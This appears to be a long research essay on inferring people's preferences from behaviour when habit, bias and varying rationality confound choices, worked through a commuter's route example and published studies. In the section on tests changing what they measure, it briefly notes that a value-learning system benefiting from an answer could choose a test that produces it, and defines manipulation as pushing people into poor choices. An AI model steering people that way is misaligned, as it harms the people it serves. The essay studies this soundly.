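Each reading of the commuter's mornings can be written as a pair, with β at 0.2 per minute throughout:

| Reading | What she wants | How she chooses | Days on the old road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | The shortcut, by 5 minutes | From habit with probability 0.685, otherwise by the standard rule | 77% |
| Preference | The old road, by 6 minutes | By the standard rule | 77% |
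| Bounded-means | The shortcut, by 5 minutes | By adjusting a default of 9 to 1 for the old road | 77% |

The five minutes in the discounting row comes from assuming that she cares only about time, not from the reading itself.

Stranger pairs of preferences and decision rules fit her choices just as well. She might want nothing and follow a fixed rule, or she might hate the old road and usually pick the option she likes least. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves a similar result for choices between two options when the default is unknown, so neither a more flexible model nor more choices of the same kind will show which pair is correct.

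This is a serious problem for a system that acts on its conclusions. Suppose each road could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the commuter. A self-driving car that always takes the shortcut could leave her 2 points worse off each trip, if the old road is worth 1 to her and the shortcut −1. Tossing a coin every morning limits her average loss to 1 point whichever road she prefers, and no strategy guarantees a smaller loss. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

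### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Here, each explanation pairs a set of preferences with a procedure for acting on them. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that a preference for simplicity favours the wrong pairs.

Suppose a program contained an accurate account of the commuter's wants and failings, so that it could work out what she would do in any situation. A few more lines could turn those actions into a new reward function, which gives her a point whenever she does what she in fact does, and add a planner that always takes the most immediate reward. This absurd account can't be much longer than the accurate one. It may well be shorter, because the accurate account also has to record how far each decision falls short of what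 she wants. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and an accurate account would have to include that difference. Reversing the sign of every reward in the accurate account and having its planner do the opposite gives another account of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite of what she really wants.

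The proof that absurd pairs are among the shortest depends on a programming language in which these few operations are easy to write. Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture that the accurate pair is longer, and they support this partly by pointing out that people have long failed to find a simple theory of human rationality.

Observing her in more environments doesn't help either, because the policy in the theorem already covers every situation. A value learner that also watched her during roadworks, in fog and on Saturdays would have more behaviour to explain, but each reward function could still be paired with a planner that accounts for all of it. The proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough assumes that we know how she chooses.

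Inference works when the value learner considers only a few planners. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the argument, gives this as the reason Evans and his co-authors could infer preferences from the choices of biased agents. They allowed six planners, none of which systematically acted against the agent's preferences. Even so, some of their conclusions left more than one explanation open, for example that the person's choices are very noisy or that she doesn't realise how much weight she will give to nearby rewards.

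Restricting the planners is what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, an assumption about the planner or the reward function that can't be deduced from observations. They think people must share many such assumptions, because we often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

People disagree about how hard these assumptions are to find. When Armstrong summarised the result on LessWrong, a reader replied that there were plenty of natural ones. That morning the reader had picked up a kitchen knife, considered making a sandwich or committing self-harm with it, and made the sandwich. To the reader, this seemed enough to reject the theory that people always do what they want least. Armstrong answered that each such example rules out some candidates but leaves a great many others, and that nobody had defined the natural assumptions in enough detail to make the inference work.

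The sandwich example refutes the theory only if we already assume that the reader didn't want to be stabbed, which few people would doubt. It is nearly as safe to assume that the commuter would rather save five minutes if nothing else were at stake. The three readings differ on whether something else is at stake.

### What the flexibility test has to assume

The flexibility test is still useful, but an observer has to say beforehand how a person with given wants should respond to a change of circumstances. Suppose the commuter stays on the old road after roadworks slow it down. An observer who assumes that she responds sensibly to every change she knows about can take this as evidence that she likes the road very much, but one who assumes she has a strong habit can infer almost nothing about her wants. The observer must also assume that the roadworks haven't changed her wants, or know how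 they have. Without these assumptions, her response is compatible with any reward function.

A test designed for one kind of planner can miss another. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem mathematically for people who learn from experience which option is best but misperceive some of the results. Suppose a woman choosing between cafés notices only 80% of the good coffees she drinks. A café where half of the coffees are good will seem to her like one where 40% are. If a second woman without this bias chose between cafés that really were that much worse, her visits would follow exactly the same pattern, so an observer who sees only which café each woman enters can never tell the two apart.

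The observer could arrange a long run of bad coffees at one café. An unbiased customer would learn from this and leave. A customer with a strong confirmation bias explains away evidence against her beliefs, so she would keep going back if she was sure the café was good. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the observer can distinguish these two customers with as little error as desired by making the run of failures long enough. But this test wouldn't identify the woman who overlooks good coffees, because she recognises bad ones as well as anybody, so the observer has to guess the type of bias before choosing a test.

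### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Nobody will guess a person's planner exactly, so it matters how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard choice rule can tolerate, given unlimited data. The rule correctly identifies the best course of action for anyone who takes every option at least occasionally and the best one most often, even if their choices don't follow its exponential formula. An occasional lapse into habit therefore does no harm. A commuter who would rather take the shortcut but takes the old road on 77% of days doesn't meet this condition, because the road she takes most often isn't the one she prefers.

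If a value learner also needs to rank the alternatives that aren't best, the only error the standard rule tolerates is a wrong β, and overestimating β can still do harm when the record of behaviour is limited. The older assumption that people choose optimally tolerates no error.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate also asked whether a nearly correct planner at least gives a nearly correct reward function. They found that the inferred rewards can be badly wrong even if the value learner is only slightly mistaken about what actions lead to, or about how much less the person values later rewards.

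For example, giving up 1,000 points today for 1,010 tomorrow is worthwhile to someone who values tomorrow's points at 99.5% of today's, but not to someone who values them at 98.5%. If a value learner uses the wrong figure, it may have to explain the person's decision to accept or refuse by a like or dislike they don't have.

These are worst cases. Part of the problem is people who are almost indifferent. If the commuter prefers one road by a tenth of a minute, she takes it 50.5% of the time, so a tiny error in the record can reverse the conclusion. But she would lose very little by being sent the wrong way. Skalse and Abate also point out that the results may improve if we can rule out some reward functions in advance without ruling out the true one.

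Xing gives an example in which the preferred option is chosen more often in every comparison, but the inferred ranking is still wrong. In a version with roads, suppose a driver prefers A to B and B to C. She picks A over B and A over C only 55% of the time, because she barely attends to those differences. She picks B over C 73% of the time, because she notices that difference more. If a value learner sees each comparison equally often and assumes the same β for all three, it will rank B above A, since B's large margin over C raises B's score. A habit that affected only some comparisons could distort a ranking in the same way.

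In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no model of human choice will ever be entirely free of error, except possibly in very narrow domains. The choice between two roads has already produced three models, even though it is about as narrow as a domain can be.

### Six ways to test the commuter

For each pair, the table gives the predicted share of days on the old road after a change, or what the commuter is expected to choose or say. Each prediction depends on the assumption in the last column.

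| Intervention | Discounting | Preference | Bounded-means | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stakes, so that the shortcut saves 20 minutes | 69% | 14% | 14% | Habit ignores the stakes, and the penalty for leaving a default is proportional to the divergence |
| Give her more time to think | 12% | 92% | 55% | The extra time doubles β and stops the habit, and she spends it comparing the roads |
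| Make sure she knows about the shortcut | 77% | 77% | 77% | She knew already |
| Remove the familiar cue | 27% | 77% | 27% | The habit or default goes, and nothing she values goes with it |
| Let her set the route the evening before | Shortcut | Old road | Shortcut | She wants the same thing in the evening as in the morning |
| Ask her which road she prefers | Shortcut | Old road | Shortcut | She knows, and says so |

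More time is the only change that separates all three readings. If it raises her β, she takes the old road more often if she likes it and less often if she doesn't. The experiments that revealed habits under time pressure partly support this row, but nobody has shown that extra time doubles a commuter's β.

If telling her about the shortcut changes her behaviour, she didn't know about it, as with some of the Underground passengers before the strike. All three readings are then wrong, because each assumes that she knew.

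The discounting and bounded-means rows often agree because those two pairs contain the same reward function. A navigation system that only decides which road to suggest doesn't need to choose between them, but a council predicting traffic does. Raising the stakes may not distinguish the two models, because the bounded-means model with a squared penalty predicts 67%, too close to the discounting model's 69% to tell apart in practice.

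The observer can also measure how long she takes to decide. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained a little (0.035 bits).

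A quick turn could reflect habit or a strong preference, but someone with a strong preference for the old road would take it on more than 77% of days. If the commuter weighs the roads each morning and finds them fairly close, she should often hesitate. If habit produces the 77%, she should turn quickly on most mornings and hesitate, if at all, on the days when she considers the shortcut. This test would be hard to apply to a driver who can decide a mile before the junction, and judging angles is a very different task from choosing a road.

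### What happens when the cue goes

Moving house or changing schools can remove the cues for a habit, which allows the effect to be studied in the field. Wood, Tam and Witt (2005), in *Changing circumstances, disrupting habits*, followed 115 students who were transferring to a new university. About a month before and a month after the transfer, the students reported how often they exercised, read a newspaper and watched television, and in what circumstances. Their habits tended to survive if the circumstances stayed similar, for instance if someone who used to read the paper alone still did so. When the circumstances changed, the habits weakened, and in some cases the students' behaviour came to depend on their intentions.

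A fixed liking for newspapers would not predict this. But the students weren't assigned to their new circumstances at random. Someone who loves running may look for a place with a track, so a strong preference could keep both the setting and the behaviour the same. A new campus also changes how convenient each activity is.

Verplanken and colleagues proposed that people's values influence their behaviour more for a period after they move house, an idea they call habit discontinuity. In *Context change and travel mode choice* (2008), they surveyed 433 employees of an English university. Among those concerned about the environment, people who had recently moved drove to work less often than people who hadn't. On the discounting and bounded-means readings, the movers were already concerned before they moved, but their old routine kept that concern from having much effect. But people who dislike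 driving may also choose homes near a bus route, and a survey taken at one time can't rule this out.

Verplanken and Roy's later field experiment, *Empowering interventions to promote sustainable lifestyles* (2016), deals with part of this problem. It involved 800 people, half of whom had moved within the previous six months. Some of the movers and some of the others received advice and help to encourage 25 environmentally friendly behaviours, and about eight weeks later everyone reported what they were doing. The intervention had more effect on the recent movers, and this advantage seemed to last for about three months after a move. People still chose whether to move, however, and those who had just received the advice may have overstated how much they were doing.

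A short diversion that brought the commuter to the junction from an unfamiliar side would be a better test than a house move, which would change the length of both routes. If she took the shortcut during the diversion but went back to the old road when it ended, the sight of the usual approach would probably be part of the reason she takes the old road. If she instead went out of her way to rejoin the old road during the diversion, the preference reading would look much stronger.

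### Asking her

A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that people's judgments about their own preferences could also be evidence. Unlike the simple agents in the theory, a person can consider a statement about what she wants and approve or reject it. The commuter could say she would rather save the five minutes, or that she takes the old route because of the bakery.

In the formal argument, her answer is just more behaviour. Anything people say about their wants is compatible with a planner that makes them lie, so treating testimony as evidence requires another normative assumption. We make this assumption all the time, and a value learner without it would have little chance of understanding anybody.

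The assumption is not always safe. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, experimenters argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice, and some participants then changed their minds about which answer was rational. The commuter may say she prefers one road right after a question about wasted time, and the other after a conversation about the view.

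People are particularly unreliable when they explain why they do things. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair furthest to the right and only 12% chose the pair furthest to the left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. The coffee drinkers Mazar and Wood studied similarly tended to overlook habit. If we ask the commuter why she takes the old road, she will probably give a reason even if she doesn't have one.

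A value learner should therefore give more weight to what she says she would like than to her explanation of what she does. It can also test the explanation. If she says she goes the old way for the bakery, she should take the shortcut more often when the bakery is closed. If she says she goes that way for the view, she should take the shortcut more often on dark winter mornings. When a reason fails two or three such tests, the value learner can discount it without concluding that she lied.

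Neither a choice made in advance nor one made in the moment is automatically a person's true preference. The imaginary eater in Peysakhovich's model, for example, ordered a smoothie for tomorrow and ate a doughnut today. Trusting the route a driver picks in the evening over the one she picks the next morning assumes that she judges her interests better in advance. This seems right for five minutes of driving, but less so for a person who always plans to work on Sundays and is always glad when she doesn't.

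### Inferring wants from other wants

If evidence about the roads can't tell the readings apart, evidence about the rest of her life may help. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes that a value learner should infer some of a person's values from their other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because he can infer this from things nearly everyone wants, such as good health.

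On his account, an outcome is worth whatever the person values in it for its own sake, plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose catching flu is worth −100 points to Miriam, and she thinks a vaccination would cut her chance of catching it from 10% to 4%. If she has no other feelings about vaccinations, this one is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 points to her. A value learner could work this out before she ever made an appointment, or it could infer from an appointment that she wants to avoid flu.

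Suppose the value learner has evidence that the commuter pays for an earlier train when she travels, leaves parties on time to see her daughter before bed, and complains about queues. It can infer that she would probably like the five minutes, without using any observations of her mornings at the junction. Both the mixture model and the default model need this kind of outside evidence.

However, the method can only estimate what the shortcut would do for her other aims. If she is fond of the old road for its own sake, we can learn little about that from her views on trains and queues. The method also starts from values that somebody has already inferred, so a mistake about how she chooses trains would carry over to the roads. It also assumes that her values fit together, which Infante and colleagues doubt. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about values that rest on false beliefs, such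 as those of a smoker who would stop if they knew smoking was harmful.

### When a test changes what it measures

Armstrong's post begins with an imaginary agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch. The agent then presses a different button until the outsider uses the switch again. Perhaps the agent always wanted to press the first button, and the switch overrides its wishes. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the switch frees it from some constraint. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing. All three descriptions fit the agent's behaviour, even though we know that behaviour completely.

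Closing the old road for three months could work like the switch. If the commuter stayed on the shortcut after the road reopened, the closure might have freed her from a habit, given her a new habit that she would have been happier without, or led her to like the shortcut because she now knows it well. A value learner could not infer from this test that she had preferred the shortcut all along. A system that benefits from a particular answer could also choose the test that produces it.

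Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates a person when it pushes her into situations where she chooses badly by the standard of her own reward function. This definition is sensible, but we can apply it only if we already know her reward function. Until then, an observer can prefer tests that are short and easy to reverse, and ask her what she wants both before and after the test. A week's diversion is less likely than a three-month closure to give her a new taste, though she will still have her old habit, which could draw her back when the diversion ends.

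## People who are flexible in some domains and rigid in others

A value learner may be able to tell habit from preference without closing a road to see how a driver responds. A woman who never thinks about her route to work may think carefully about what she buys, and the value learner could infer from her shopping how much she values her time. It could then use that figure to work out how much of her driving is habit.

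### Shopping and driving

Suppose she can pay her supermarket €3 to have her order ready when she arrives, which saves her ten minutes, and she does so 73% of the time. Her β is 1 per euro, so when one option is worth a euro more to her than another, she picks it 73% of the time. The ten minutes must therefore be worth a euro more than the fee:

value of 10 minutes = €3 + ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 1 ≈ €4

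That comes to €0.40 a minute. The value learner can check β if the fee changes. If the supermarket raises the fee to €5 and she then pays it 27% of the time, the same β and €4 explain both figures.

On her way to work, a shortcut saves five minutes and costs nothing, but she takes it on only 45% of days:

value of 5 minutes = ln(0.45 / 0.55) / 1 ≈ −€0.20

Taken alone, her driving implies that a minute is worth about −€0.04 to her, as if she would pay to arrive later.

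A value learner that assumes one β and one value of time for everything she does can reproduce both percentages only with an implausible β of about −0.47, which would mean that she values a minute at 9 cents and usually picks the option she likes less. A separate β for driving doesn't help either if a minute is worth €0.40 to her everywhere. Random error pulls choices towards an even split but never past it, so something else must be drawing her to the old road to explain the 45%.

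Her shopping provides a baseline for measuring that pull. At €0.40 a minute, the five minutes saved are worth €2, so she would be expected to take the shortcut on 88% of days. That corresponds to log odds of 2, but her actual log odds are −0.2, a gap of 2.2. In the default-policy model, a default favouring the old road by 9 to 1 would produce this gap, because ln(9) is about 2.2. But a woman with no habit would make the same choices if something about the old road were worth €2.20 a trip to her.

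The anchor also depends on the assumption that her values are the same in both domains. Ten minutes in a supermarket queue with a bored toddler may be much worse than five extra minutes alone in the car with the radio on. If so, habit (or a liking for the road) has less to explain:

| Value to her of saving a minute in the car | Gap left to explain | Default odds for the old road, if habit explains the gap |
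|---|---|---|
| €0.40, as in the supermarket | 2.2 | 9 to 1 |
| €0.10 | 0.7 | 2 to 1 |
| −€0.04 | 0 | Even |

The comparison also assumes that β is the same in both domains. If her β were 0.5 when she drives, the gap in the top row would shrink to 1.2 and the default odds to about 3.3 to 1. Mindermann and Armstrong's result implies that her behaviour alone can't confirm these assumptions, but the value learner can ask her whether she minds the drive as much as the queue.

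### Are careful choosers careful everywhere?

A single β for each person would make more sense if people who choose consistently in one domain also did so in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this on 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had two years of records of each person's meat and vegetable purchases. They also asked each person to complete 22 rounds of dividing 100 tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, at different exchange rates.

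Chen and colleagues measured how closely each set of choices fitted some stable set of preferences. On their main measure, a score of 0.95 means that stable preferences can explain every choice if we overlook waste of up to 5%. People's scores in the supermarket were unrelated to their scores in the experiment. Another 302 customers did three experimental tasks, about risk, sharing and food, and their scores were moderately correlated across tasks. Within the supermarket, correlations between types of food and between years were generally low. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills rather than one.

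Noise could explain part of the missing correlation. The supermarket choices were more random than the experimental ones and varied with the season, the time of day and discounts, and noisy scores correlate weakly even when they measure the same ability. The correlations within the supermarket also improved when the researchers assumed more about the form of people's preferences. Another problem is that the scores measure consistency, which is different from flexibility, so a shopper who bought the same basket every month, whatever the prices, would get a perfect score. The study is therefore a reason for a value learner to estimate β separately for each domain, but it provides little evidence about how habits vary between domains.

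With only a few observations in each domain, these estimates will be rough. Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, so it seems safer to err slightly low, as simulations in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also suggest. A value learner that applied the β from the woman's shopping to her driving could easily set it too high.

### Letting competence vary with the situation

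The simplest way to let competence vary is to replace β with a function β(s), which gives a different precision in each state s. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, worked out the mathematics, though with almost no data. As with a single β, one person's behaviour determines only the product of β(s) and the reward. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share the same goals but differ in where they are competent. Assuming shared goals is reasonable when an experimenter has given everyone the same task, but commuters may want different things from their drive.

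Another solution is to calibrate β on a task with known rewards, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as necessary for estimating it. A third is to change how much attention the person pays. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a person demonstrates a task to a robot, then gives more demonstrations after being asked to attend to particular features of the task. In the second set, the method assigns high precision to those features and low precision to the rest. It assumes that the person's reward function is the same throughout. The shopping anchor also relies on this assumption, which is safer here because the person is doing the same task both times. For the commuter, this would mean asking her to think about journey time for a few mornings, instead of relying on what she does in a supermarket.

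Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate competence from a large set of demonstrations by different people. One person might be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming, and a household robot should learn each job from whoever does it well. Their model gives each person an expertise level ρ between 0 and 1 in each situation:

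P(action) = ρ × P(action for an expert) + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

The expertise measure ρ is 1 for an expert and 0 for someone who acts at random. The method learns the expert policy and each person's expertise together. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 tests, which included robot control and chess endgames.

The same behaviour can still have two explanations. If someone turns right 70% of the time, an expert might do the same, or an expert might always turn right and this person might have a ρ of 0.4, since 0.4 + 0.6 / 2 = 0.7. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method can find the right explanation under certain conditions, mainly that the skills each situation requires are already known and that the situations have enough skills in common. A low ρ for the dishes then implies something about the same person's ρ in other situations, which the data may contradict.

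This model treats incompetence as randomness, so it cannot represent a pull towards one option. If most other drivers took the shortcut, the model's closest fit for a woman who takes it on 45% of days would be a ρ of 0, which predicts 50%.

### Planning further ahead in some moments than in others

How far ahead a person looks can also change from moment to moment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows for this with State-Conditional AIRL, a method that builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). In AIRL, one program learns to act like the demonstrator while another learns to tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's, inferring a reward function in the process. State-Conditional AIRL trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up that reward over a different number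 of steps and uses a learned estimate for whatever comes later. A further program sets each policy's weight in each state.

They tested it on 52 people who steered a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. The pedestrian policies looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead, and the driving policies between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. The table gives the share of moments in new episodes when the person took the action the model rated most likely.

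| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| Several depths, same mixture throughout an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| State-Conditional AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Copying people's actions, with no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the mixture can change within an episode, so letting foresight vary with the situation seems to have improved prediction by three or four points. But copying predicted best, and it infers no wants, so better prediction doesn't prove that the inferred reward is right. The rewards from standard AIRL and the new method were also roughly as similar as those from two runs of the same method, with correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. The new method therefore improved prediction without much changing what people were inferred to want, and both methods could be wrong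 about that in the same way.

The method models foresight rather than habit. Someone who looks only two steps ahead still chooses by what she expects to happen, but a driver who stays in her usual lane out of habit may not be thinking about the junction at all. The inferred depth is also only a proxy for foresight. Kim and colleagues point out that the same pattern could appear if a person's choices became more random near a vehicle while her foresight stayed the same.

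On average, pedestrians' inferred foresight was shorter when they were next to a vehicle, while drivers' was longer when they were close behind another car. Different people did the two tasks, and the driving result varied considerably between training runs. If the driving result is reliable, the effect of danger on foresight depends on the domain, and a value learner would have to estimate it separately in each one.

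### When tastes look like errors

Precision and expertise describe how well someone pursues a goal, but people may also pursue slightly different goals. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model each demonstrator as acting on a shared true reward plus a personal deviation from it, with her own β. In small grid worlds with simulated demonstrators, policies learned this way did about 30% better on average than those from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

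A deviation can represent a pull towards the old road, which β and ρ can't. But the method can't distinguish a habit from a taste, and treats deviations from either source as errors. The reward it infers as true is largely what people have in common. If one woman takes the old road because she loves the view, and nobody else cares about it, her love of the view is treated as a personal bias that the value learner should remove. If every driver in town takes the old road out of habit, the habit becomes part of the true reward.

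The model would fit just as well if the shared reward were zero and each person's deviation explained everything she did. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising large deviations, but they can't guarantee that the method will find the true reward. It makes sense to call the differences between people errors when they are all trying to land the same simulated spacecraft, but people who want different things from their lives have no shared true reward to deviate from.

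### Flexible choices are not a fair sample

A value learner could avoid modelling habits by learning only from choices that respond to circumstances. Economists face a similar problem when a default affects what some people choose. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, imagine an internet company that needs customers' permission to use their data. 40% of customers give permission when they have to opt in, compared with 65% when they have to opt out.

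Suppose the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and a default never makes anyone less likely to choose the default option. The 40% who opt in under one policy and the 35% who opt out under the other are all choosing against the default. Goldin and Reck assume that such people choose what they want. So 75% of customers would choose the same way under either policy, and 53% of those want to share their data. The remaining 25% accept whatever the default is, so their preferences can't be inferred from their choices. The share of all customers who want to share their data could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 65%.

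An analyst could narrow this range by assuming that the 25% want the same things as similar customers who ignore the default, but that may be wrong. When Goldin and Reck studied enrolment in a company pension plan, they found that how much the default affected employees was strongly related to whether they wanted to be in the plan. They therefore couldn't treat employees who ignored the default as typical of the rest, though they still concluded, under assumptions they consider plausible, that most employees wanted to be in the plan.

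One person's flexible domains may be just as unrepresentative of her life, depending on why she is flexible there. She may be flexible in the domains she cares about most, because she thinks hardest about them. If she pays to save time only when her toddler is with her, €0.40 is too high a value for a minute in the car, and her driving will look more habitual than it is. She may also be flexible where she has time to think. If she shops on a free Saturday, a minute may be worth less to her then than on the way to work, and the anchor will be too low for her commute.

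People are also flexible in domains that are new to them. Someone who has just discovered jazz may play six musicians in a week, but she may only be finding out what she likes. Giles and Chan mention this problem for recommender systems, because people may not know how much they enjoy a kind of music until they have tried it. A value learner shouldn't assume that each of that week's choices reflects a settled taste.

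Inferring preferences from flexibility may be most misleading about what people hold sacred. A man who wouldn't eat pork for £10,000 may switch phone contracts every year to save £5 a month. A value learner trained mainly on his flexible choices would pick up his taste for bargains but almost nothing about his religion, so its biggest mistakes would be the ones he was least likely to forgive.

Comparing different people in the same domain avoids the need to compare different domains. Handel did this in the health insurance study described earlier, which used new employees to show what people choose when they have no plan to keep. According to LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), these employees were almost identical demographically to the roughly 1,500 who had joined a year before them. The comparison assumes that people who joined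 a year apart want the same things, which their similarity makes plausible, but it doesn't assume that a person values health insurance the way she values groceries.

Goldin and Reck suggest changing how easily a default sways people without changing what they want, for instance by varying the time pressure. If the commuter had an hour to spare whenever she chose her route for a week, she might become flexible about her driving. Her choices that week would then be better evidence of which route she prefers than anything she does in a supermarket.

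### When flexible people get more say

A value learner that serves many people has to combine what it learns about each of them, and some will be flexible in far fewer domains than others. People who are old, ill or working two jobs may have little time or energy to compare options. Kim and colleagues cite research that found people can't plan as far ahead under time pressure, and Chen and colleagues cite studies that link consistent choices to education, income and wealth. Tiredness alone may matter less, since McLaurin and colleagues found only a small effect of sleepiness. But a small disadvantage adds up if it affects the same people in every domain.

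Suppose a bus company asks a value learner whether to replace its staffed ticket desk with an app. Sixty regular passengers would each gain the equivalent of €1 a month, and another forty would each lose €2. If everyone counts equally, the company should keep the desk, because the gains would total €60 a month and the losses €80, a net loss of €20.

The sixty choose with a β of 1 per euro, but the forty are often tired or unwell, and their β is 0.25. When both the desk and the app are available, the forty choose the desk 62% of the time. A value learner that assumed a β of 1 for everyone would infer that losing the desk would cost each of them only €0.50. The total would then be €60 − €20 = €40, and the company would close the desk. The assumption of equal precision would make these passengers count for a quarter as much as the others, although nobody decided that they should.

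Estimating a separate β for each person would correct the €0.50 to €2, but a low estimated β can still reduce a person's influence in another way. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method fits one shared reward to everyone's behaviour and gives more weight to people with a higher β. This makes sense for learning to play chess, where we should learn more from a grandmaster than from a beginner. But if the value learner used the same weights to add up the passengers' gains and losses, it would again get 60 − 0.25 × 80 = €40.

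These weights wrongly make a person count for less when the evidence about them is less reliable. A low β makes it less certain how much someone stands to lose, but it doesn't make the loss smaller. If the evidence shows only that the desk is worth between €0 and €4 to each of the forty, with €2 as the best estimate, the expected total is still −€20. The value learner should use β when it estimates what each person wants, and count everyone equally when it adds up the results.

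How much weight someone's behaviour gets as evidence is hard to separate from how much their interests count. When evidence about someone is poor, a good statistical estimate relies partly on what other people want. Suppose the value learner gives each tired passenger's own behaviour a weight of one quarter and the average of the sixty flexible passengers a weight of three-quarters. It would then estimate that each of the forty tired passengers gains 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 1 = €0.25 from the app. Even if everyone's estimated gain counts equally, the total would be 60 + 10 = €70, which is further from the truth than before, because the estimates for the forty are based mostly on what the other sixty want.

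A better comparison group would help, such as other passengers in poor health who had plenty of time to choose. Asking people to compare options would also help. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that when people act very badly by their own standards, asking them to compare two options reveals more about what they want than watching them act. A value learner should therefore put more effort into asking the people whose behaviour reveals least about what they want. This costs more per person, and a company that avoids the expense will tend to design its services for customers whose wants are cheap to infer.

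Measuring everyone's wants in euros can also understate what poorer people want. A woman who can't spare €3 may never pay to skip the queue, even if she wants the ten minutes more than anyone else in the shop. Her refusal is a flexible, well-considered choice, but it reflects how little money she has as well as how much she values her time.

Even a value learner that understood everyone perfectly could harm some people by helping others out of their habits. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, estimated that if employees overcame their inertia and chose better plans for themselves, they would substantially worsen adverse selection, in which people who expect high medical bills concentrate in the most generous plan. Healthy employees who stay in that plan out of habit help keep premiums down for colleagues who are ill. A value learner that moved each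 healthy employee to a cheaper plan would be giving them what they wanted, but their colleagues might have to pay more.
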